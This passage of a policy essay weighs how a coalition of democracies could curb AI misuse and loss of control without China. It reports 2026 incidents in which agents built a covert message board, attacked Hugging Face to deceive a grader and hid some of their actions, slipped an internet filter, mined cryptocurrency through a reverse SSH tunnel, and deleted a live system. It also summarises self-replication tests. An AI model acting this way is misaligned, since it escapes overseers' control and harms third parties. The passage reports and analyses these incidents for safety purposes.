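The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the Senate bill and says that many leading American companies already meet its standards. This makes a law easier to adopt, but a law is still needed. If companies with 90% of the market screened their orders, they would stop fewer than 90% of attackers, because an attacker can look for a company that does not screen. Voluntary screening catches careless or ignorant attackers, and a binding rule can also reach the firms that would otherwise sell to anyone in the country.

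Buyers can turn to suppliers outside the coalition, just as they can turn to models outside it. A man in Ohio whose order an American company refuses might try one in a country without screening rules. This would be harder than downloading a model, because he would have to pay a foreign company and wait for a parcel that customs officers may open. Members could ban imports from companies that do not screen and punish buyers who evade the ban. But small parcels are hard to find among millions of others, so the ban would probably work better against laboratories that could lose their licence than against someone already planning a crime.

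The coalition could also use access to its market to encourage screening, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade. If American, European and Japanese universities could buy only from companies that screen every order, a Chinese company would have a commercial reason to screen even if Chinese law did not require it. A company that sells only within China would not have that reason, and an attacker outside the coalition could buy from it without going through any of the members' controls.

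Screening has limits inside the coalition too. It works best on sequences that resemble known dangers, so AI systems that design new sequences may make it less reliable. Olvera notes that some dangerous organisms occur in nature, and an attacker who used one would not need to order DNA, though turning it into a weapon on a large scale is a hard engineering problem. These limits are a reason to add controls on materials and equipment, which governments have been coordinating without China for 40 years.

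### The Australia Group, a weapons regime without China

The Australia Group is an informal club of governments that coordinate their export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, traces its origin to the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. A United Nations investigation into chemical weapons use in that war found that chemicals, equipment and materials had come from several Western countries. Fifteen states and the European Commission founded the group in 1985. A few years later, investigators found that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant, and members tightened their controls considerably. They extended the controls to cover biological weapons in 1991.

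The Australia Group (2026) now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. Members keep five common lists of what to control, including dangerous pathogens and the equipment for working with them. They share intelligence about suspicious purchases and agree not to undercut a member that has refused a sale. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, none of this is legally binding, and each government decides whether to license an export. The Australia Group is therefore looser than the partial AI regime that Amodei proposes.

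Brockmann credits the group with setting the standard for controls on these goods. Many non-members use its lists, and the Philippines and Singapore have adopted them into law. A 2004 United Nations resolution helped by requiring every state to have export controls. Formal commitments have spread more slowly. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007, and only Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro have formally pledged to follow the group's rules without joining.

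The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* acknowledges that the group's effectiveness is difficult to gauge. Governments know which licences they refused, but they often can't tell whether the buyer gave up, found another supplier or learned to make the goods at home. A lack of biological attacks does not show that the group prevented them, since few people may have tried.

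The group's original problem was unusually easy to address because Western companies were supplying Iraq and Libya, so Western governments could do much of what was needed by regulating their own exporters. The group has less influence when a buyer can go elsewhere. Brockmann lists the spread of the chemical and biotechnology industries among the group's challenges, and each new producer outside the group is a possible alternative supplier. When members met in June 2026, they were still discussing weapons activities in Russia, Iran and North Korea. International inspectors had just reported a significant find of undeclared chemical munitions from Syria's former regime. Export controls may have made such programmes slower or more expensive, but they did not prevent them all.

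China has both imitated and opposed the group. According to the UK government, China expanded its list of controlled chemicals in 1998 to signal a commitment to tighter export controls, but stayed outside the group. More recently it has put forward three UN General Assembly resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which criticise export-control clubs that choose their own members. Beijing might likewise reject a coalition's authority over DNA screening but adopt a similar rule for its own companies, especially as it has its own reasons to keep pathogens from terrorists.

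The Australia Group's experience applies better to materials than to AI models. In 2002 its members extended their controls to knowledge sent by e-mail, phone or fax, so a company might need a licence before sending production instructions abroad. A government can enforce such a rule when it knows the exporter and the customer. But when a company in Beijing publishes a model on the internet, no exporter in a member country has sent anything, and anyone could download it. A coalition that copied the group could therefore make a pathogen harder to produce, but people could still get advice from the model as easily as before.

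### Diseases that spread and diseases that do not

Smallpox spreads easily from person to person, but anthrax rarely does. An attack in Jakarta with a non-contagious agent could kill many people there, but it would not make people in Tokyo ill, so not every failure abroad puts members at risk. Members can also do much to protect themselves from such agents within their own territory, by screening DNA orders and watching for attackers who try to bring an agent in.

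A contagious agent exposes members to releases in every country. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the chance of a release over some period is 3% inside the coalition and 3% outside. If the agent does not spread and the outside attackers have only local targets, members face a 3% risk, which they could in principle eliminate. If the agent spreads worldwide, they face a 5.9% risk, and 3% would remain even if they prevented every release on their own territory.

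Contagious weapons thus pose two problems for a regime's members. An outbreak that starts outside the regime can spread to them, just as loss of control outside it can harm them, and, as with other misuse, attackers denied members' models can turn to models the regime does not cover. This is the clearest case against the claim that a few states can contain misuse. The claim is stronger for non-contagious agents, provided that members control the materials as well as the models.

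Members can still reduce the damage once an outbreak begins. A disease's *reproduction number* is the average number of people each infected person infects. If that number is 2, cases double with every round of infection, so health authorities that act three rounds earlier face an eighth as many new cases. If a fully effective vaccine has already protected 60% of the population, the number falls from 2 to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. Twenty infected travellers would then lead to about 100 cases, including their own.

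A coalition can prepare by stockpiling vaccines, building factories that can switch quickly to new ones, and testing travellers or waste water for unfamiliar diseases. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

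These defences work best against diseases for which a vaccine exists or can be made quickly. Against a new disease, members would at first have to rely on early detection and on limiting contact between people. If the outbreak began outside the coalition, early detection would depend partly on how soon the government there noticed it and told others. Members can look for the disease at their own airports, but a warning from the country where it started could come several rounds of infection earlier.

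## Loss of control that begins in a member's laboratory

Members may have to wait for a warning when an outbreak starts abroad, but most of the strongest AI systems run in laboratories in member countries. To reduce the risk that a system escapes from a company in San Francisco, the American government can, without Beijing's agreement, regulate how the company trains it, what permissions it has and which networks it can reach.

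### Degrees of loss of control

A law against loss of control has to define it, and official definitions differ. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers cases in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That arguably happens already, for example when a model cheats on a test. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for systems that are outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A company required to report every loss of control would have many to report under the European definition and probably none so far under the other.

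Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more damage and to interrupt whatever it has already started. For example, shutting down an AI system that had released a pathogen would not stop the epidemic.

A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues set the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at an economic loss of about $1.4 billion. They took the $1 billion figure that American security agencies used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data was a national-level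 event, and adjusted it for inflation.

The degrees do not depend on where the harm occurs. Even a deviation can harm people outside the developer's premises, and bounded loss of control almost certainly would, because that much damage could rarely occur entirely inside a laboratory. Only strict loss of control is by definition impossible to stop. In the bounded case, people can still stop the harm, though they may be unable to undo it.

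A regulator should not rely on the dollar threshold alone. Stix and colleagues use one estimate of economic loss for both severity and persistence, because the scenarios they studied rarely describe how hard the harm would be to stop. If a model copied itself to servers in several countries and then did nothing for a year, it would cause almost no economic loss, so the incident would count as a deviation even if nobody could find all the copies.

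The team reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their cost. The least costly would come to about $30 billion, and four end in human extinction. The incidents of 2026 were far smaller than any of the 12.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on an unreleased model. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

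METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did instead. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw offered no way in, and the agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They all had permission to install software packages from a shared store. One agent found that it could leave messages for the others by creating folders there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

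Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to deceive it. One agent took charge and sent hundreds of assignments to others. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the early explanation that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked.

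Stix and colleagues advise developers to consider everything a permission makes possible and to grant only what a task requires. These agents set up their message board with only the minimum permissions for installing packages. A developer following the advice would have had to notice that agents could also use a package store to exchange messages.

Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. METR does not know why they ended then. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune. CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* mentions that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to investigate.

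The attack was a deviation, since the damage was small and ended within days. It shows that harm can leave a laboratory without its staff knowing. It is weaker evidence that harm crosses national borders, because Hugging Face is an American company, although people worldwide use its site.

### Other incidents of 2026

An incident in Australia is clearer evidence of cross-border harm. In June an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, even though Australia is an American ally and belongs to the same international network of AI testing bodies as the United States.

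On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one model published a malicious package to a public Python software library, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Google has also disclosed breaches. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

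All these incidents appear to be deviations, and no reported loss comes near the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even $100 billion would be about 70 times the threshold. A botnet of that size would run on computers in nearly every country, so its victims would need help from governments that had no say over the laboratory where it began.

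### Reporting and investigating incidents

Prompt reporting would address the delays in these cases. A member could require its developers to tell the authorities within days when an agent enters a system without permission, and members could agree to warn any country affected. Australia would then have heard about the Medicare files in June or July, if OpenAI had noticed the incident by then.

A duty to report losses above $1.4 billion would not have covered anything that happened in 2026. Unauthorised access is a better trigger for reporting because a developer can recognise it before anyone has added up the damage. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control.

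A report contains only what the developer has discovered and chosen to include. METR therefore wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones to find out what drove the agents' behaviour and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and three investigators spent six days on its premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. There were so many that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it did, although only on a small scale. Investigators therefore can't fully trust the logs of a misaligned system.

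OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. METR states that, apart from omissions noted in the account, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. But it also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's terms and wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies do not offer that, the reader suggests, the law should compel them to after serious incidents. Investigators would then not need to stay on good terms with a company to be let in.

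### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators address a different failure, in which a company does not follow its own safety practices or misjudges whether they work. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors, according to The Indian Express. They would examine training as well as finished models. There is a precedent in banking, where some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff.

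Evaluators based at OpenAI might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It began only about three days after the message board appeared, and OpenAI's own employees did not stop it. But the evaluators could have started investigating at once. METR's investigators did not arrive until 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack, and had to return twice for more data.

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn, but thezvi argues that the companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised. Outsiders with that much access would see trade secrets, and protecting those secrets is expensive and inconvenient. A regime could resolve this by legally requiring evaluators to keep those secrets and forbidding companies to withhold evidence relevant to safety.

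Laboratory evaluators also see little of what happens once customers use a model. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the central gap in current monitoring. In one of its examples, from December 2025, Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage.

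Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers, that would look for signs such as unexpected copying between servers or an agent doing far more than its task requires. They rate detecting copying as low in feasibility from public data and high if regulators can get data from infrastructure companies. A member government can order cloud companies in its territory to provide that data. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers would leave fewer traces for the monitors to find.

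### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long relied on such arguments. An AI developer might have to submit one before a large training run, to guard against starting something that nobody knows how to contain.

For the July tests, OpenAI would have had to argue that its agents could not contact one another or reach the open internet. A sceptical reviewer might have asked about the package store. The developer would have to find the hole before the agents did, or convince someone else that there was none. The reviewer could also miss the hole, especially if the developer wrote the argument and chose the evidence.

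thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Independent auditors would help only if they could reject a weak argument and stop the run.

Even a good safety case leaves some risk. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions could cause loss of control even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because nobody can guarantee that complex software will never fail. They recommend emergency plans as well as prevention. A coalition could rehearse such plans and agree, for example, on who has the authority to disconnect a data centre and how quickly its operator must respond.

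### Pauses with and without a regime

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without a law requiring it. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

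On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported that later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

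These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work when it sees a reason to. But each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and its competitors were free to carry on. OpenAI had already resumed its largest run when the September incident occurred, and nobody outside the company had the power to require more evidence before it resumed. The incident does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since a different run may have had different safeguards.

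*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer would pause certain research and development whenever its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause similar work while they investigated the danger together. Competition law is one of the main obstacles, because rival companies that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. A member government could remove that obstacle by writing an exemption or by ordering the pause itself.

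The value of these rules depends on how much of the danger comes from members' own laboratories. The known incidents of 2026 all began at American companies. This suggests that the members' share is large, but the pattern arises partly because those companies run the most advanced agents and have begun to disclose their failures. A Chinese laboratory could have had similar incidents without telling anyone.

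Most of these rules would also reduce members' lead only slightly, though a long pause would reduce it much more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China.

### How long members can delay

Let *L* be the coalition's lead in months, and let *D* be the number of months by which its rules postpone a critical capability, such as the ability to evade human control. If outside developers keep their pace, the remaining lead is

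L − D.

Every month of delay uses up a month of head start, and once *D* is larger than *L*, an outside developer arrives first.

Amodei hopes that slowing down would give researchers "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, close to the lag that the AI Security Institute measured in hacking. If the lead is seven months, a one-year American delay would let Chinese developers reach those levels five months before the Americans, and a two-year delay would put them 17 months ahead. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead because American companies often keep their best models in-house at first, but even a nine-month lead would be shorter than a one-year delay.

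Amodei himself argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed down more (Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). His extra year or two therefore requires a longer lead, an agreement with China, or Chinese developers who slow down when the Americans do.

In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) expects chip controls and protection against model theft to widen the lead over the next three to five years. That may be too late for the botnet he fears within 6 to 12 months.

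### Whether a pause helps a less careful developer

The main objection to a long delay is that it may only change which laboratory loses control. Amodei warns that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He thinks that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Donald Trump opposes slowing down at all and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

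Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks people have asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than they have demonstrated it. He wants to know which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. For loss of control, the relevant lead is in systems that can act on their own and resist correction.

A careless developer can still cause a catastrophe if it reaches the critical level second. In the earlier illustration, members carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and outsiders 4%. If a delay gave members time to halve their risk to 5%, the outsiders' risk would have to rise above 9% for the total to be higher than without the delay. That could happen if outsiders reached the critical level first, with no published safety methods or earlier failures to learn from. The objection is serious, but its strength depends on how much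 being first would raise the outsiders' risk.

ChinaTalk questions the assumption that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American laboratories slowed down. It compares the Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. An American slowdown would leave them fewer new models and methods to copy.

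ChinaTalk uses work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to estimate how much this help shortens China's lag. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on its own should give them a lead of about 13 months. Unauthorised distillation seems to cut that lead by about six and a half months. The evidence for that figure is scarce, and ChinaTalk suspects that all the ways of following the American laboratories together cut the lead by somewhat more. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of these methods.

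To see what this would mean for a delay, suppose a Chinese developer can either follow the Americans and reach each capability seven months after them, or work alone and reach it 13.5 months after the Americans' original date. Suppose also that it takes whichever route is faster.

| American delay | American lead if China keeps its pace | American lead if China partly follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
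| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 12 months | −5 months | 1.5 months |
| 24 months | −17 months | −10.5 months |

On these assumptions, the first six and a half months of delay don't shorten the lead over China, because China is following and slows down too. After that, China advances faster on its own than by following, and each further month of delay shortens the lead by a month. The lead would be just long enough to allow one extra year of delay, but not two.

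The calculation probably understates how much of the American lead a delay would use up. Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned from American models, so they would not fall back to 13.5 months behind when the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk also finds that Chinese developers seem to be closest to the frontier in agentic coding. A model that can program on its own can help build its successor, so the lead may be shortest in an ability that matters a great deal for loss of control.

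Members also cannot assume that blocking distillation will lengthen their lead and that an American slowdown will still slow Chinese developers as much as before. Anthropic claims that early evidence shows its new protections cut the data that distillers obtain by 90–99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American models, so an American slowdown will slow them less.

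The form of the slowdown also matters, because a limit on computing power would slow work inside the laboratory. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power accounts for 13 months of lead, each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

Delaying the public release of models would do less harm to the lead, and might even widen it, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them. But capabilities inside the laboratory would keep growing at the same rate. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them.

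## Loss of control that begins outside the regime

A Chinese company could lose control of an agent however carefully American companies train and confine theirs. Suppose an agent in a data centre in Hangzhou gets onto the internet during training, copies itself to a server in Brazil and from there breaks into computers in Osaka and Rotterdam. Japan and the Netherlands could not have inspected the laboratory or stopped the training run. The chance of such an accident is *b* in the earlier sums, and members cannot reduce it by regulating their own developers.

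Loss of control could also begin with an open-weight model. A small firm in Lagos might download a Chinese model, use it as an agent to run its website, and find that the agent has taken over other people's servers and nobody can shut it down. Neither the developer nor the Chinese government would know the firm was running the model, so neither could warn anyone. The company that rents the firm its server would be more likely to notice the problem.

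### What is known about AI systems that spread by themselves

To spread like this, an agent has to get money or computing power, obtain a copy of its own weights, start the copy on another machine, and keep it running while people try to remove it. In April 2025 the British AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests those four abilities with 20 groups of tasks. The institute told the models to attempt the tasks, so the results don't show whether a model would try this without being told to. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models could rent servers, write programs that spread from machine to machine, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to keep copies running for long.

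By December 2025 two newer models had success rates above 60% on the institute's self-replication tests. The institute still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. Outside a test, a copy has to keep paying for its server or hide on somebody else's, where the owner may be watching. But the models of 2026 are much better at breaking into networks, so these results probably understate what is possible now.

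An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, but it still needs hardware to run on. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it will not fit on an ordinary laptop. Copies of the largest models would mostly have to run in data centres, where cloud companies can look for them. A small program that sends prompts to a model hosted elsewhere could run on almost any computer, but the host could cut it off.

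The best-documented incident at a Chinese developer happened at Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and builds AI models. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an Alibaba agent called ROME, describes how the company's firewall flagged a burst of violations from its training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations returned in several training runs, and the team found that their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

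The agent diverted some of the chips meant for training to cryptocurrency mining. It also opened a *reverse SSH tunnel*, a connection from inside the network to an outside computer, through which that computer could send commands back in. Such a tunnel bypasses filters on incoming traffic. Nobody had asked the agent to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

The team describes no attempt by the agent to copy itself, and the harm it reports fell mainly on Alibaba. Like the 2026 incidents at American developers, this was a deviation by the standards of Stix and colleagues. However, the agent had obtained computing power and a connection to the outside, two of the things it would need to spread. The incident also shows that a Chinese laboratory can lose control of an agent during ordinary training, in this case for coding and similar office work.

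### Making an accident abroad less likely

Members can give outside developers better safety methods without asking them to join anything. Alibaba's engineers would clearly benefit from a reliable way to stop agents from misusing their tools. After the incident, they wrote their own training examples in which an ordinary task contains a hidden security trap and the agent avoids it. They also called on other researchers to keep studying the problem.

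Developers in the two countries already share methods. *Let It Flow* reports that the team trained ROME partly on examples generated by stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude. A developer willing to use an American model's examples to teach its agent coding would probably also adopt an American monitoring technique if it were cheap and did not make the agent worse at its work. A technique that doubled the cost of training would spread less easily, and publishing it would not oblige anyone to use it.

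Members can also offer to exchange warnings. If a Chinese company told American researchers how its agent had escaped, the researchers could check their own laboratories for the same weakness. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this kind of message, though it is not clear what they would use it for.

### Noticing the intruder and keeping it out

If an agent does escape, its victims have to notice it and then work out what it is. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI took four more days to identify the model, even though the two American companies were on good terms. A Japanese hospital that found an unknown agent on its network might take far longer to trace it to a laboratory in China, and the laboratory might deny responsibility.

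Mistaking an accident for an attack could be more dangerous than the accident itself. If Washington believed a runaway Chinese AI agent was a Chinese military weapon, it might retaliate against a government that was fighting the same agent. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants in a simulated meeting of senior American security officials had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise found that identifying who was behind the attack was essential to shaping the international response.

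Members can speed up detection by requiring cloud companies to report signs such as sudden copying between servers, which Bollinger and colleagues want an international body to watch for. They can also require cloud companies to check who is renting large numbers of AI chips. These rules work whether an agent comes from Hangzhou or San Francisco, but only where members have authority over the data centre.

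Better-protected networks slow an agent's spread much as vaccination slows a disease. Suppose each copy sets up 1.5 others on average before somebody removes it, so the number of copies keeps growing. If members own half of the servers it can reach and secure all of them, a copy that chooses its targets at random will set up only 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak will die out, even in countries that did nothing.

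An intelligent agent would soon stop choosing targets at random. Once it learned that members' servers were secure, it could focus entirely on servers elsewhere, where each copy might still set up about 1.5 others. The outbreak would continue even though members had protected their own machines, and the agent could keep looking for a way into them. Members would therefore have reason to pay for better security in poorer countries outside the coalition, especially those with large data centres.

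### Emergency measures against an AI that has spread worldwide

The most practical responses are local. A cloud company can delete the copies it finds, and a government can cut the power to a data centre or separate part of a network from the rest. But if the copies are on servers in China, only China can do these things without an attack on Chinese territory.

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined measures that could work everywhere at once. He considered only steps that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and he assumed an AI so threatening that its opponents would accept great damage to everyone else.

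His most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. The pulse from one explosion is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, with gaps between them while the atmosphere recovered. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulses could therefore wreck the power grids people depend on while the AI survived in a protected building. The explosions would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, unless Washington had convinced them of its intentions.

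Another option is to shut down the internet, which might stop copies of the AI from spreading further and coordinating with one another. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- **Routing.** The few large networks that carry traffic between all the others could stop announcing the routes to their addresses. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these networks probably have their headquarters outside the United States.
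- **Names.** The domain name system turns the name of a website into a numerical address. At the top of it are 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. If all of them stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired.
- **Cables and exchanges.** Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges, together with important groups of cables, would disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,500 exchanges and 600 cables, as well as satellites and private links.

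Of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. A coalition of democracies could therefore shut down the root servers without China. Vermeer considers this the more tractable method, but an AI could use numerical addresses, which work without the root servers. A shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial control systems. It would leave every existing copy of the AI in place, and people would have to search for the copies without the internet.

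Vermeer's last option is to send other software after the AI. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would look for copies of the AI and delete them. Both would do less damage than a nuclear pulse or a shutdown, but nobody has built either, and both could escape human control. The restraints needed to keep a hunter under control might also prevent it from winning. However, it could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal.

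Vermeer doubts that any of these measures would be reliable, though he thinks software tools are more promising than the others. He concludes that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and on agreeing in advance on a joint response. His doubts concern an extreme scenario, not an incident like Alibaba's, which a firewall and a few engineers could handle.

### Why China might prevent an accident without joining

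China has a reason to prevent its laboratories from losing control of their AI systems, whatever the coalition does. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would probably reach Chinese computers first, and an AI able to take power from humanity would take it from the Chinese Communist Party too. If Chinese leaders see this, they may impose strict rules on their own developers without signing any agreement.

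The argument is strongest for the worst catastrophes. Suppose a precaution would cost China $2 billion and reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by five percentage points. The expected saving is $5 billion worldwide. But if only a fifth of the damage would fall in China, the expected saving there is $1 billion, and a government that counted only its own losses would not pay for the precaution. If the accident would kill everybody, China's own loss would be total. A selfish government therefore has ample reason to prevent human extinction, but it may do too little about a botnet whose victims are mostly abroad.

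China also has to believe that the danger is real. Xi Jinping has spoken as if he does. At the White House in September he called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and he repeated the point when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Such statements are easy to make. Better evidence would be China making its developers run expensive tests, or delaying a valuable model because the tests went badly.

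Even a warning that is believed may come too late to be of much use. Alibaba had the advantage of a cloud business with a professional security system, and the firewall's alerts reached the team before it had noticed anything in its training data. A smaller laboratory might have missed them. Even at Alibaba the first explanation was wrong, and a more capable agent might hide its traffic better. The government in Beijing depends on the company to recognise an accident and report it.

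Rivalry with the United States could lead China to hurry AI development even if it believes in the risk and would see an accident coming. Suppose Chinese leaders rate a loss of control as a harm of 100 and American domination as a harm of 60. Hurrying raises the chance of losing control by five percentage points, which adds 5 to the expected harm, but lowers the chance of American domination by ten points, which removes 6. They therefore hurry. If hurrying lowered the chance of domination by only five points, it would remove only 3, and they would take more care. These invented numbers illustrate why a government might knowingly run a risk that it sincerely fears.

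The coalition's own chip controls may delay the moment when a Chinese laboratory could lose control of a very powerful system, but they may also convince Beijing that being careful would leave it too far behind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that China rents in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is still close enough to the United States to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. A much larger American lead might ease the pressure by making the race look lost, or it might make Chinese leaders more desperate.

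### How the motive to stop terrorists compares

China's interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists is easier to establish. Every large state already accepts that terrorism is a threat and has had police and intelligence services working on it for decades. Refusing dangerous requests also slows a laboratory in the AI race less than holding back its training runs would. Arab48's *Washington and Beijing open a communication channel for "superintelligence" incidents* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed runaway agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

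A government may do little about terrorists who attack only foreigners, but it cannot count on an escaped AI to spare its own citizens. This difference matters less if the terrorists use a contagious disease, which could spread back to the country whose AI model helped make it.

The record so far does not suggest that China's self-interest is enough. Chinese companies have kept publishing capable open-weight models whose refusals anyone can remove, and Beijing has not stopped them. It may think the danger is still small, or that the commercial benefits are worth it. If fear of misuse has not led China to restrict these releases, a coalition should be cautious about relying on the less familiar fear of losing control to make China slow down some of its most valuable research.

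### The American-Chinese dialogue and its incident channel

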